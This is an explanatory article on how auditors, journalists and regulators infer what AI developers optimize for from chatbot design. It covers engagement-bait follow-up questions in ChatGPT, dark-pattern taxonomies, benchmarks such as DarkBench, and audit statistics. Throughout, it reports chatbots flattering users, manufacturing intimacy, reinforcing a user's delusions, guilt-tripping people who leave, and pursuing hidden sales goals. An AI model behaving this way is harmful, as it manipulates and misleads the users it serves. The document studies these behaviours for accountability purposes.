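# Inferring what AI developers are optimizing for from how their products are designed

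## What it means to infer intent from a product's design

AI companies publish statements about what their systems are for. They also decide how those systems look and talk, what they cost, and what their default settings are. Auditors, journalists and regulators treat these decisions as evidence of what a company is really pursuing, and compare them with its statements. Researchers did this with websites and social media before AI, and most documented AI cases concern consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT.

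In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that its goal "isn't to hold your attention" and that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for. After OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, the senior AI editor of TechRadar, a technology news site, asked ChatGPT what a heart valve replacement is. ChatGPT explained it well, with pictures, and then offered four more topics, the last of which was famous people who have had the operation ("there are quite a few"). Half an hour later, the editor was still reading about Mick Jagger and Bill Clinton. In *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions*, he concluded that the offers had much more to do with keeping him there than with helping him.

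OpenAI soon changed the behavior. In its *ChatGPT release notes* for March 16, the company announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduces "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". On May 5 it replaced that model with one that it said asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions.

The gap between what OpenAI said and what the editor found is narrower than it looks. In the August 2025 post, OpenAI also wrote that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. Someone who asks about heart surgery may well want to know the risks and survival rates, which were two of the four offers. The trade outlet MediaCat UK suggested two explanations that don't involve a wish to trap users: OpenAI had built the newer model to handle long pieces of work, which might lead it to invite more questions, or the model had developed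 the behavior without OpenAI introducing it.

A *design choice* is something about a product that its developer decided and could have decided differently. A *stated commitment* is something a company says it will do or aims for, in a policy, specification, advertisement or public statement. OpenAI's post is clearly a stated commitment. The teasers are harder to classify because they may have come out of training without anyone specifying them. If so, they were *emergent behavior*, and OpenAI's design choice was what it did once it noticed them.

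### Four findings behind "they intended it"

People who say a company intended some effect of its product can mean different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

They may mean that the effect was an *optimization target*, an outcome the company tries to increase, such as daily returns to the app. OpenAI's remark about returning users comes close to describing such a target, though a company can track a number without trying to increase it.

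They may mean an *accepted cost*: a harm or side effect the company knew of and shipped anyway. The technology columnist Mike Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, drew this inference when OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. Among other restrictions, OpenAI had barred the teen version from suggesting that it has personal feelings for the user. Elgan took this as an admission that the company knows the adult version does harm, can switch the harm off at will, and leaves it on. The launch shows that OpenAI considered these behaviors unsuitable for teenagers, but not that it considers them harmful to adults. The claim that OpenAI can switch them off at will also looks doubtful. In October the children's media watchdog Common Sense Media tested the teen version and found that the promised guardrails were not working, as Dupré (2026)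 reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*. OpenAI may not have been able to remove the behaviors even after publicly promising to.

A *neglected risk* is a harm the company could have looked for but did not measure. In May 2025 ChatGPT spent nearly a month persuading a user named Allan Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, went through more than a million words of the transcripts with Brooks's permission, and reports in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) that OpenAI's own safety tooling repeatedly flags ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. The transcripts alone don't show whether OpenAI had that tooling in May or ran it on conversations like this one. If OpenAI had it and never ran it on them, the risk was neglected. If somebody ran it, saw the flags and carried on, the harm was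 an accepted cost.

An *accident*, finally, is an effect the company neither wanted nor could reasonably have foreseen.

A hypothetical feature shows how little an interface reveals about its developer's intent. Suppose a chatbot app displays a card at eleven at night that reads "Can't sleep? I'm up too," with a single button that opens a chat. Over the next few months, people who see the card spend an extra hour a night talking to the app. Any of the following could explain how the card came about.

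| Finding | What happened at the company | A fact that would separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization target | Managers wanted more late-night use and picked the card because it produced the most | A launch memo that gives minutes after midnight as the measure of success |
| Accepted cost | Managers wanted new subscribers. A trial revealed the extra hour, and they launched anyway | A trial report, dated before the launch, in the inbox of the person who approved it |
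| Neglected risk | The team counted taps on the button and nothing else | Logs holding the time of every message, and no sign that anyone looked at them |
| Accident | The button led to a five-minute breathing exercise. Months later another firm's phone update made the card reappear whenever the screen lit up | Normal use until the date of the phone update, and a quick repair after it |

A finding about intent applies to one effect of a feature, not to the whole feature. Managers who targeted late-night minutes may also have accepted, or never checked, how badly their users slept. A finding can also change over time. The effect in the last row is an accident only until the support staff understand the complaints. If the card is still misfiring a year later, the company has accepted the problem.

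### Beer's maxim

One school of thought would discard the table. Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in systems, held that "the purpose of a system is what it does" (admirers shorten it to POSIWID). He used the phrase in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979). In an address at the University of Valladolid, printed as *What is cybernetics?* (2002), he called it a basic dictum and a better starting point than the usual assumptions about good intentions. He saw no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do what it constantly fails to do.

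Beer gives the example of a car company that was slow to move spare parts between repair shops. The company may have wanted to keep little money tied up in parts, but to Beer, whose car developed new faults while it waited, this was a system for not supplying spare parts. He admitted that such examples may be absurd, but thought they supported his view that the observer attributes the purpose to the system. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, similarly quotes him as saying that a good observer works from the system's actions and the state they lead to. Beer's rule for describing systems deliberately leaves out what the managers intended, so it can't prove what they intended, although people now tend to use it that way.

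Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, attacked the maxim that "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID) in 2025. He argued that a hospital that cures two-thirds of its cancer patients is trying to cure as many as it can, and that the rate is no higher because cancer is hard to cure. *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, his reply to readers who disagreed, turns the example into a test. The hospital would eventually adopt a cheap and easy way to cure more people, but it would fire anyone who proposed bringing a rising cure rate back down to 66%. Both reactions are what we would expect if its purpose were to cure as many patients as possible, and not if its purpose were to keep the rate at 66%. Alexander also complained that people who quote the maxim pick whichever effect they like least and call it the purpose. He had seen it used against the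 American justice system both for locking up too many people and for letting criminals off.

Many of Alexander's readers defended a milder claim. They argued that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, we should consider whether that purpose matters less than another one that it does achieve. Alexander agreed that we should consider this, but he objected to a slogan that makes it the only possible explanation. Systems also fail because the problem is hard or because interest groups have distorted them.

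The milder version applies to AI products only when the company knew about the failure and could reasonably have fixed it. The hospital wants to cure the remaining third of its patients but can't, whereas a developer that knows its late-night card keeps people awake can quickly delete it. If the developer leaves the card in place, that is evidence about its priorities. The strength of that evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival.

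OpenAI's teasers look only moderately bad by this standard. The company began cutting them within two weeks of releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, which counts against the view that it wanted long conversations above all else. But users were complaining loudly by then, and MediaCat UK reported that several guides to suppressing the teasers appeared within two days of the first post about them. A company that cared only about keeping its users might also have cut them.

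### Whose intention?

Saying that "OpenAI wanted" something treats the company as if it had one mind. In the invented example, the growth team may have wanted the extra hour, the safety team may have wanted users to go to sleep, and the card may have been their compromise.

Leah Libresco Sargeant, one of Alexander's readers, proposed a test based on the Catholic principle of double effect, which deals with acts that have both good and bad results. Under her test, one asks whether the system would gladly keep the good results and drop the bad ones if it could. Alexander found the test interesting but described a charity to which it is hard to apply. Critics suspect that the charity exists to pay its chief executive. If it could help the poor just as much without an executive salary, the board, junior staff and donors would accept the change, but the chief executive would refuse. The charity's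 actions result from compromises among these people, so it is unclear what its purpose is.

There may be no fully satisfying answer, but a workable one is to judge intent by decisions rather than states of mind. A company intends an outcome when someone with the authority to approve a design does so because of that outcome, or when the company's standing rules, such as the targets that decide bonuses, reward teams for producing it. By this standard, an engineer's private hopes don't count, and neither does a chief executive's sincere dislike of addictive products if every product team has a quarterly goal for minutes of use. Sargeant's test also becomes easier to apply, because it now concerns a specific person's decision. We can ask whether the manager who approved the card would have approved a version that brought in the same subscribers without the extra hour.

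A company can have conflicting intentions. In the August 2025 post, OpenAI announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. The sample reminder has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", and neither is labeled as a way to stop. An outsider can't tell whether two teams disagreed about the wording or nobody thought about it.

### The layers of a chatbot

Different people decide different parts of a chatbot, so an accusation about intent has to start by locating the behavior.

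The deepest layer of a product's design is training. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, the developer trains it further with *reward signals*, scores that make some responses more likely than others. The scores may come from paid raters, other models, or users who click a thumbs-up. Research staff choose the signals and how much each one counts, but they don't write the resulting responses. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of social behavior in chatbots, explains that models trained on people's preferences can learn to manufacture intimacy because flattery and claims of unique understanding reliably win good feedback. Such training commonly produces *sycophancy*, a tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest, which is hard to remove afterwards. In April 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become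 sycophantic. At the time, former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin argued that prompting alone can't easily reverse the trait once fine-tuning has fixed it in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025). So a product can keep showing a trained behavior for a while even if its developer dislikes it.

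The layer above training is the system prompt, written instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A product team can rewrite it in an afternoon, and a business that builds an app on another company's model usually writes its own. This layer is the most useful for inferring intent because a person had to write the instructions.

Product designers decide the interface, including its buttons, menus, notifications and choice of voices. Much of their work is adding or removing *friction*, the steps, delay or discomfort between a user and an action. For example, the TechRadar editor found a switch for follow-up suggestions in the mobile app's settings. The website, where he did most of his chatting, had no such switch, so he had to write an instruction to the model, which reduced the suggestions but didn't end them. Interface design can also produce an *anthropomorphic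 feature*, one that makes a system seem like a person. Designers pick the voice, for instance, though a claim to have feelings more likely comes from training or the system prompt.

A *default* is the setting that applies to a user who changes nothing. Product managers usually choose it, with help from lawyers when privacy is involved. OpenAI's release notes list a feature from October 2026 that suggests the user's next message in Codex, the company's coding tool, as on by default, while sharing a phone's location with ChatGPT, added in March, is off by default.

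Senior executives decide pricing, and pricing changes how much an extra minute of use is worth to the company. In April 2026 OpenAI began showing advertisements to users of its Free and Go plans in Australia, New Zealand and Canada, but not to users of its more expensive plans. When a user pays only a flat monthly fee, each further message adds to the company's computing costs but not its revenue, while a user who sees advertisements may bring in more money by staying longer. The company therefore has a motive to encourage longer use on the plans with advertisements that is absent or weaker on the others, though subscribers who enjoy long chats are presumably also more likely to renew.

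OpenAI described its March fix for the teasers as an update to the model, which suggests they came from training or the system prompt rather than the interface. That is consistent with MediaCat UK's suggestion that the teasers were an emergent habit, but doesn't confirm it.

### Engagement and how companies measure it

*Engagement* is how often and how long people use a product, as measured by the company. Outsiders sometimes get limited evidence of it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) used a regression to predict how many messages remained in a conversation after any given message. When a message expressed romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. This correlation may not mean that romantic messages prolong conversations, because people who are already attached to a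 chatbot probably both flirt more and stay longer.

A company can measure the effects of a design choice with an *A/B test*, in which it gives different users different versions of a product and compares their behavior. For example, it could give half its users a model that turns down romance and learn within weeks how this changes the number of messages they send. Developers can therefore know the effects of their choices far better than any critic, and a test result in a company's files can show that it knowingly accepted a risk it seemed to have neglected.

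Engagement is not bad in itself. Critics usually object that a product contains a *dark pattern*, a design that steers users toward what benefits the provider but harms them. Huang and colleagues describe a conversational counterpart, the "engagement hook", which is anything a chatbot does, beyond what the user requested, to prolong a chat, bring the user back later or make the user emotionally dependent on it. The example of the celebrity heart patients fits that description well. Whether it is also a dark pattern depends on how much it harmed the user, and the TechRadar editor's account is mixed. He regretted his half hour, but he also wrote that he didn't mind the habit too much.

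### What each kind of investigator has to show

An auditor has to show what a product does, how often, and under what conditions, but doesn't have to show motive. Huang and colleagues gave 26 models 969 opening messages, some taken from real ChatGPT conversations and the rest rewritten from them. Another model then judged the replies against nine requirements, such as not flattering the user and not posing as a replacement for human company. Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, failed 67.3% of the checks. Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, failed 13.8%, the lowest rate of any model tested. A drop that large is good evidence that developers can change the failure rate, but it is no evidence that xAI ever wanted a high rate or set out to lower it. The benchmark also covers only single replies, so it leaves out notifications and time limits, which are part of the interface and the defaults.

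Journalists can publish an inference about motive as long as readers can tell it apart from what was observed. The TechRadar editor quoted the offers he received and then said what he was convinced of, so readers are free to disagree. A reporter who wants to state as fact that a company sought an outcome needs evidence from the right-hand column of the table, generally documents or people who were present when the decision was made.

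Regulators have to prove whatever state of mind the law requires, and some consumer protection rules require none. Under those rules, an agency can win by showing that a design misled people, without determining which of the four findings applies. An agency that alleges a knowing violation does have to determine this, but unlike the auditor and the journalist, it can often compel the company to hand over the launch memo.

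## Gathering the evidence and showing that a feature was chosen

Suspicion about a chatbot often starts with one striking conversation, like the TechRadar editor's half-hour exchange about celebrity heart patients. To use it as evidence, an auditor has to show that the product regularly behaves this way, which takes patience and a fairly ordinary method. The auditor also has to show that someone at the company chose this behavior, which is much harder because the developer writes very few of the chatbot's words.

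### Fixing the claim

The auditor should write down a testable claim before opening the product. For example, the claim could be that, on a new free account, ChatGPT ends more than a fifth of its answers to health questions by offering to reveal a fact it has hinted at but withheld. "ChatGPT baits its users" is too vague, because almost any closing question would support it and nothing would count against it. The auditor also needs a list of questions to ask, a rule for scoring the replies, and a result that would disprove the claim. Without these, the auditor could easily collect fifty screenshots and report only the worst three.

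Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, offer a long list of things to look for. Their May 2026 report for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights nonprofit in Washington, describes 37 dark patterns in five groups:

- Data and memory exploitation, such as implying that a chat is private when company staff may read it.
- Informationally misleading design, such as presenting a chatbot as a therapist.
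- User autonomy compromised for engagement, such as rewarding people for logging in every day.
- False social and emotional connection, such as a chatbot discussing a film it "watched".
- Incentivized and coercive monetization, such as inflated claims about how many other users have found love in the app.

The researchers gathered published lists of dark patterns in websites, games and other technologies, kept the ones that could apply to chatbots, worked out how each might appear in one, and looked for examples. They describe the examples from their own test prompts as indicative, not reproducible. The result is a catalog of possible patterns, and it can't be cited for how common they are because the researchers didn't count how often any of them occurs. They had found no examples of at least two of the 37: chatbot companies making users pay to keep something they already had, and companies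 exploiting moments of emotional vulnerability, for instance to show advertisements. Readers of 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* could easily miss these limits, because the article presents the work as a study of how chatbots "prey on people's emotions".

The labels are also applied broadly. When the researchers asked about furniture for a particular style of room, ChatGPT and Claude asked for the room's dimensions and the user's budget. Joshi and colleagues classify this as "Privacy Zuckering", the practice of getting people to share more than they meant to, though they grant that such questions can be helpful. It would be hard to recommend a sofa without the answers. An auditor can treat a pattern from the list as a hypothesis, but still has to say what would distinguish the harmful version from good service.

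### Recording the product

Companies show different people different versions of a product, so a researcher's personal account is a poor way to study what users in general see. It reflects years of that person's usage history and only one age, country and price plan.

Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, show what a careful recording involves. They examined five popular companion apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi) on factory-reset phones, using accounts that nobody could trace to a researcher. One person followed a script through each app in three rounds: signing up, using all the free features, then buying a subscription, trying the paid features and canceling. The team also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours, recorded any notifications it sent, then reopened it and sent a message. For the second and third rounds, two researchers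 separately marked up each app's recording, then compared notes. They logged 87 instances of dark patterns that mislead users or hide or delay information they need, and disagreed about only four.

After the first round, the team dropped questions that had produced few or no hits. This is sensible for describing what the apps contain, but it would cause a problem in an audit of intent. Someone asking what a company is pursuing also needs to know which profitable tricks it passed up, and the shortened checklist no longer records them.

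Age matters because some companies run a separate product for minors. According to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on the role-playing platform Character.AI, users aged 16 to 18 get a smaller choice of chat styles, and since November 25, 2025 the platform has barred underage users from open-ended conversations with its characters. An auditor with only an adult account would not see these restrictions. The study also notes that signing up with a false age is easy. This makes it easy to compare adult and minor accounts, but it also means the restrictions probably miss many of the teenagers they are meant for.

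Country and price matter for the same reason. A tester in Sydney on one of ChatGPT's more expensive plans would have missed the advertisements that OpenAI introduced there in April 2026. The accounts should differ in only one respect at a time. If a tester compares a Canadian teenager's free account with an American adult's paid one, they can't tell whether country, age or price explains what they find.

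For anything in the interface, the auditor counts the screens and taps an action takes, does the same for the opposite action (subscribing and canceling, say), and saves every screen with the date, the app version and the account. The date is easy to forget. Joshi and colleagues include a screenshot of a ChatGPT teaser with a caption that credits the person who supplied it but doesn't say when she took it. Their report came out about ten weeks after OpenAI's update to reduce such teasers, so a reader can't tell whether this one appeared before the update or despite it.

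### How many conversations are enough

Generated replies can vary each time, unlike a button, so the auditor has to estimate how often a behavior occurs, and small samples give rough estimates.

Suppose a chatbot shows some behavior in 30 of 100 conversations. The standard error of that rate is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far on each side. The Wilson method, which works better for small samples than the simplest formula, gives an interval of about 22% to 40%. If many auditors each ran 100 conversations and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

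Suppose a rival product shows the behavior in 40 of 100 conversations. It looks a third worse, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 3 percentage points better to 23 points worse, so the auditor can't tell which product does it more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 40%, the auditor would need about 360 conversations with each product, and nearly 1,400 with each if the rates were 30% and 35%. A small audit can establish that a behavior is common or rare, but it can't rank products that are even somewhat similar.

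These figures assume that the conversations are independent, which they often aren't. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put each test question to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps five times, in a fresh chat each time. About 95% of the time, two runs of the same question were either both right or both wrong. Open-ended chat probably varies more, but an auditor who asks ten questions ten times each still has much less evidence about the product than 100 independent conversations would provide. New questions are usually a better use of effort, with just enough repeats to see how unstable the answers are.

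Long conversations take still more work to test. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had another model play a user drifting into conspiracy theories or mania, and research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand for 20 turns. In the chat app, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred this user to outside help at similar rates overall. But GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's kept increasing until near the end, when a deluded user presumably needs them most. A test of single replies would have missed this difference. This realistic method kept the sample small, at 14 conversations for each version tested. The 280 turns in those conversations aren't independent observations, so the researchers rightly calculated their margins of error from the variation between conversations.

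Graders can also disagree about whether a reply shows the behavior. The two human graders in that study agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 across eight behaviors. At least two people should score the same replies independently, and the audit should report how often they differed.

### Versions and rivals

A finding about a chatbot can go out of date without anyone announcing a change. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results with those from a mid-August run that used the same 14 opening prompts. Both times they tested GPT-5 through its API (application programming interface), which lets programmers send text to a model without going through the app. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behavior as protective behavior, such as pushing back or suggesting help. In October it showed much more protective than harmful behavior, though its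 name on the API had not changed. GPT-4o scored about the same in both runs, which suggests that GPT-5, not the test, had changed.

An auditor should keep the prompts and rerun them after every release and at intervals in between. When comparing products, it helps to test them at the same time. For each question, Wang and colleagues waited until every session was ready, then submitted it to all of them within seconds.

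Comparing rival products is useful mainly because it shows which features are optional. Replika rewards users for logging in on consecutive days, and Linky has slot-machine games. Nomi, which sells the same kind of companionship, has no games, levels or shops, according to Rauh and colleagues. Linky's developer could therefore have left out the slot machines, and can't defend them by saying that companion apps need them. The comparison doesn't show why the developer included them.

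Ranking chatbots is a weaker use of the same data. Wang and colleagues ranked seven chatbots by their API scores and by their scores in the apps. The two rankings nearly matched on a test where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, but they were almost unrelated on MMLU, a general-knowledge test where all seven scored between about 92% and 96%.

### DarkBench and what a rate can show

The largest early attempt to put rates on manipulative replies came from Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral for six behaviors:

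- Brand bias: favoring the developer's own products, for example when a user asks which chatbot is best.
- User retention: trying to foster a friendship with the user, especially one that misrepresents what a chatbot is.
- Sycophancy: even slight dishonesty that reinforces what the user already believes, such as a conspiracy theory.
- Anthropomorphization: replying as if the chatbot were a person with experiences and feelings.
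- Harmful generation: producing dangerous or harmful content on request, such as an essay in praise of starvation diets.
- Sneaking: changing the meaning of a text while summarizing or rephrasing it.

For each category, the researchers wrote a definition and some prompts meant to provoke the behavior. They had language models produce similar prompts, then reviewed the results and reworded some of them, ending up with 660 prompts. Each of the 14 models answered every prompt once, at its least random setting, which produced 9,240 replies. Three of the models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) then graded every reply, including their own, on whether it showed the behavior. Three people also labeled 1,680 examples. The models' grades matched theirs on 86% to 89% of all judgments, but on only 72% to 78% of those about sneaking.

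The published headline figure is that dark patterns appeared in 48% of cases. This matches GPT-4o's grades, but the other two graders found dark patterns less often, as the appendix shows.

| Model | All six behaviors, graded by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Graded by Gemini 1.5 Pro | Graded by GPT-4o | User retention only, graded by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16% | 25% | 30% | 41% |
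| Claude 3 Sonnet | 19% | 30% | 32% | 54% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 19% | 30% | 33% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 34% | 36% | 77% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 30% | 39% | 48% | 83% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30% | 41% | 48% | 75% |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 42% | 49% | 65% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 31% | 45% | 53% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 50% | 55% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 43% | 51% | 56% | 78% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 38% | 51% | 56% | 65% |
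| Mistral 7B | 41% | 52% | 59% | 93% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% | 54% | 61% | 95% |
| Llama 3 70B | 44% | 54% | 61% | 97% |
| Average | 32% | 43% | 48% | 77% |

The rates depend heavily on the grader, but the broad order of the models doesn't. Anthropic's four models have the lowest rates under all three graders, two of which are competitors' products. With an average of 110 prompts per category, the margin of error on a single category can reach about nine points, so the gap between 95% and 97% for user retention is too small to be meaningful.

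Models from the same developer tend to score alike, and Kran and colleagues suggest that these rates may reflect each developer's "values, policies, and safety mindset". In their abstract, they go further and say that some models are "explicitly designed" to favor their developers' products. The benchmark can't support that stronger claim, for several reasons.

The prompts are meant to provoke the behavior being tested. In the user retention category, people tell the model they are lonely and ask it to be their friend. When one asked for a chat every day, Llama 3 70B replied that it would be delighted, and Claude 3 Opus said it couldn't commit to that. Llama's answer may well be worse for a lonely person, but a model trained only to be agreeable would give the same answer, even if nobody at Meta had thought about daily use.

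Sneaking had the highest average rate, 79% when graded by GPT-4o. A typical prompt asks the model to fix the grammar of a sentence calling traditional news outlets obsolete, and the model fails if it changes the opinion. It is hard to think of a commercial reason to want that. Frequency is a poor guide to what companies want if the most frequent behavior is also the one with the least obvious payoff.

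A high brand bias score may partly reflect accurate answers. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had the highest rates, at 64% and 63%, but the researchers also rank GPT-4 first in their example of a good answer to which chatbot is best. An OpenAI model that gave the same answer would be praising its own maker, but it might also be correct. At the low end, Mistral 7B scored 1%, and the researchers wonder whether Mistral's models were just less capable of such bias.

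Kran and colleagues note that a company's models probably share training data and methods, which could also explain their similar scores. The tests left out the consumer apps' private system prompts, where a product team's wishes are easiest to see.

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) object in *The Siren Song of LLMs* that DarkBench uses models to judge models and doesn't test whether people notice these behaviors. They showed 34 participants pairs of replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants readily spotted behaviors such as faked authority or a commercial agenda, but often took flattery and politeness for normal service. They variously named the company, the model and the user as responsible. Shi and colleagues define a dark pattern in a chatbot as manipulative whether it is "intentional or emergent", and Rauh and colleagues also use a definition that applies regardless of the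 designer's intent. These definitions are reasonable for studying harm to users, but they mean that either team's count of dark patterns may include behaviors that companies did not intend.

The DarkBench scores are out of date, since the newest model in the table dates from mid-2024. The EUDAIMONIA benchmark of Huang and colleagues and *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) cover newer models. ImpactBench is an open platform that combines more than twenty tests, including ones for emotional dependence and human agency, and applies them to models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. Both can show whether a behavior persists but, like DarkBench, they don't establish whether the developer intended it.

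### Telling a design choice from emergent behavior

Even when an auditor has shown that a behavior is real and frequent, the developer may not have chosen it. Joshi and colleagues note that dark patterns in older technologies generally come from explicit decisions, while a chatbot may produce one because of how it predicts text. An outsider can run four checks for whether the behavior was chosen, though none is conclusive alone.

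An auditor can first check whether the text is fixed or generated by triggering the same moment on several accounts and on several days. If the wording is identical each time, a person almost certainly wrote or approved it. Replika's promise of "a companion that truly cares", shown to new users when they download the app, is fixed text. When a CDT researcher told Meta AI that they had a secret, it replied "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul". That reply was probably generated, and Meta may never have seen it before. Both appear in the CDT taxonomy, but the Replika line is far better evidence of what a company wanted to say.

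Features are commonly part developer choice and part model output. When a companion app pleads with a user who says goodbye, the plea may be scripted, improvised by the model, or improvised on instruction. If a notification is worded differently every night but always arrives at eleven o'clock, the developer chose the timing even though the model generated the words.

The auditor can next check whether the behavior disappears when they use the model through the API instead of the app. If it does, something in the app is producing it, and the auditor can ask the people who built the app about it. If it persists, it more likely comes from training. Behavior can differ a lot between the two. Wang and colleagues gave chatbots pairs of stories about personal disputes, one the reverse of the other, and counted how often a model sided with the storyteller both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points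 worse in Anthropic's app than through the API.

The gap doesn't establish that Anthropic wanted a more flattering app. Companies don't generally disclose which version of a model answers in the app, so the app and the API may not use the same model, and Wang and colleagues don't attribute the gap to any particular layer. The app can also be the safer of the two. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much harmful behavior from GPT-4o through the API as in ChatGPT, where it referred users to help 40 times as often. With GPT-5, the app did slightly worse than the API. If OpenAI's product layer restrained GPT-4o, an auditor who tested only the API would have blamed the company for behavior it was already suppressing in the app.

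If the app does make the difference, the system prompt is the likely cause. An instruction such as "end every reply with a question" would show that the company chose the behavior. An instruction *not* to do so suggests that the behavior came from training and that someone at the company noticed it and tried to stop it. Finding no instruction proves little, because the company could have trained the behavior in.

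The prompt is hard to obtain, and the copies that circulate publicly may be incomplete or out of date. Wang and colleagues added such copies to their API requests to see whether the model would then behave as it did in the app. Its answers then varied from run to run about as much as the app's did, but the average gap in scores only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. Outsiders can't see what else differs between the app and the API.

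The problem is worse on other companies' websites. More than 10,000 sites already run chatbot plugins from outside suppliers. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) considers the case where a site's owner hides a sales goal in the system prompt and the chatbot pursues it through fluent advice. The paper treats detection as a classification problem, in which an auditor infers the goal from the outside, and it builds a test set from 15 models for practicing this. The suspect here is the site's owner, who may have written the instruction without the model developer's knowledge.

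The last check is whether the behavior persisted after complaints. If a company has known about an emergent behavior for a year and left it alone, keeping it is close to a choice. In ChatGPT, Kirgis and colleagues measured about a third as much harmful behavior from GPT-5 as from GPT-4o. GPT-5 was released after a wave of bad publicity about chatbots and delusions, and they take the drop as a sign that company policy can influence such behavior, which seems right. But GPT-5 still flattered the user almost once per turn. OpenAI may have decided that this much flattery was acceptable, or tried to remove more and failed. Joshi and colleagues point out that attempts to train a behavior away don't always work.

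How quickly a company fixes other faults helps show whether it is keeping a feature by choice or struggling to remove it. OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days in April 2025, and began cutting the teasers within two weeks of the release that made them notorious. Rolling back a bad update is easier than removing a behavior that every version has had, so the comparison has to be with a problem of similar difficulty. The auditor should log when the company first acknowledged the complaint, each release since then, and the measured rate in each. A rate that falls with every release suggests that the company is struggling with a hard problem. If the rate stays flat while the company fixes comparable faults within two weeks, "the model just does that" is a weak explanation.

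## Weighing a feature against other explanations

Suppose an auditor has shown that a companion app makes people feel guilty when they leave, and that someone at the company wrote the words. The company may care most about retention (keeping people on the app). Or a writer may have added the line because it seemed funny, without anyone else reading it before launch. Most features are compatible with several motives, so the auditor has to work out how much better one explanation fits than the others.

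### The odds calculation

Bayes' rule does this for two rival hypotheses:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of the first hypothesis divided by the probability of the second, before the auditor looks at the feature. The posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the feature under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second.

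The hypotheses being compared have to exclude each other. For example, one could be that the company ranks retention above users' interests when the two conflict, and the other that it doesn't. "The company cares about retention" and "the company cares about its users" are a worse pair because both are true of nearly every company.

The numbers in this example are invented. The auditor starts with odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% probability, that the app's developer puts retention first.

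The app remembers past conversations by default. The auditor thinks 90% of companies that put retention first would ship it that way, and so would 70% of other companies, because few users want to repeat details such as a nut allergy. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3, so the probability that this company puts retention first rises only to 24%. The memory feature is very weak evidence of the company's priorities, even though a journalist could easily make it sound sinister.

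Then the auditor logs out, and the app displays "Fine. I'll just sit here in the dark." The wording is identical on six accounts, so it is almost certainly a script. The auditor thinks 30% of retention-first companies would ship such a script, compared with 2% of other companies. That makes the script 15 times as likely from a retention-first company, which raises the odds that this company is retention-first to about 4.8 to 1, or 83%. The script is strong evidence even though, by these estimates, most retention-first companies wouldn't ship it, because other companies almost never would.

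If the message was instead emergent, it is much weaker evidence. Novels often include characters who don't want a visitor to leave, and any company's model could learn this behavior from them. The auditor puts the probabilities at 30% and 20%, which gives a final figure of about 32%.

| What the auditor finds after the memory default | Probability if retention comes first | Probability if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Posterior probability |
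|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scripted guilt message | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 4.8 to 1 | 83% |
| An emergent guilt message | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.48 to 1 | About 32% |
| A guilt message of unknown origin | 0.60 | 0.22 | 2.7 | 0.88 to 1 | 47% |
| No guilt message | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.16 to 1 | 14% |

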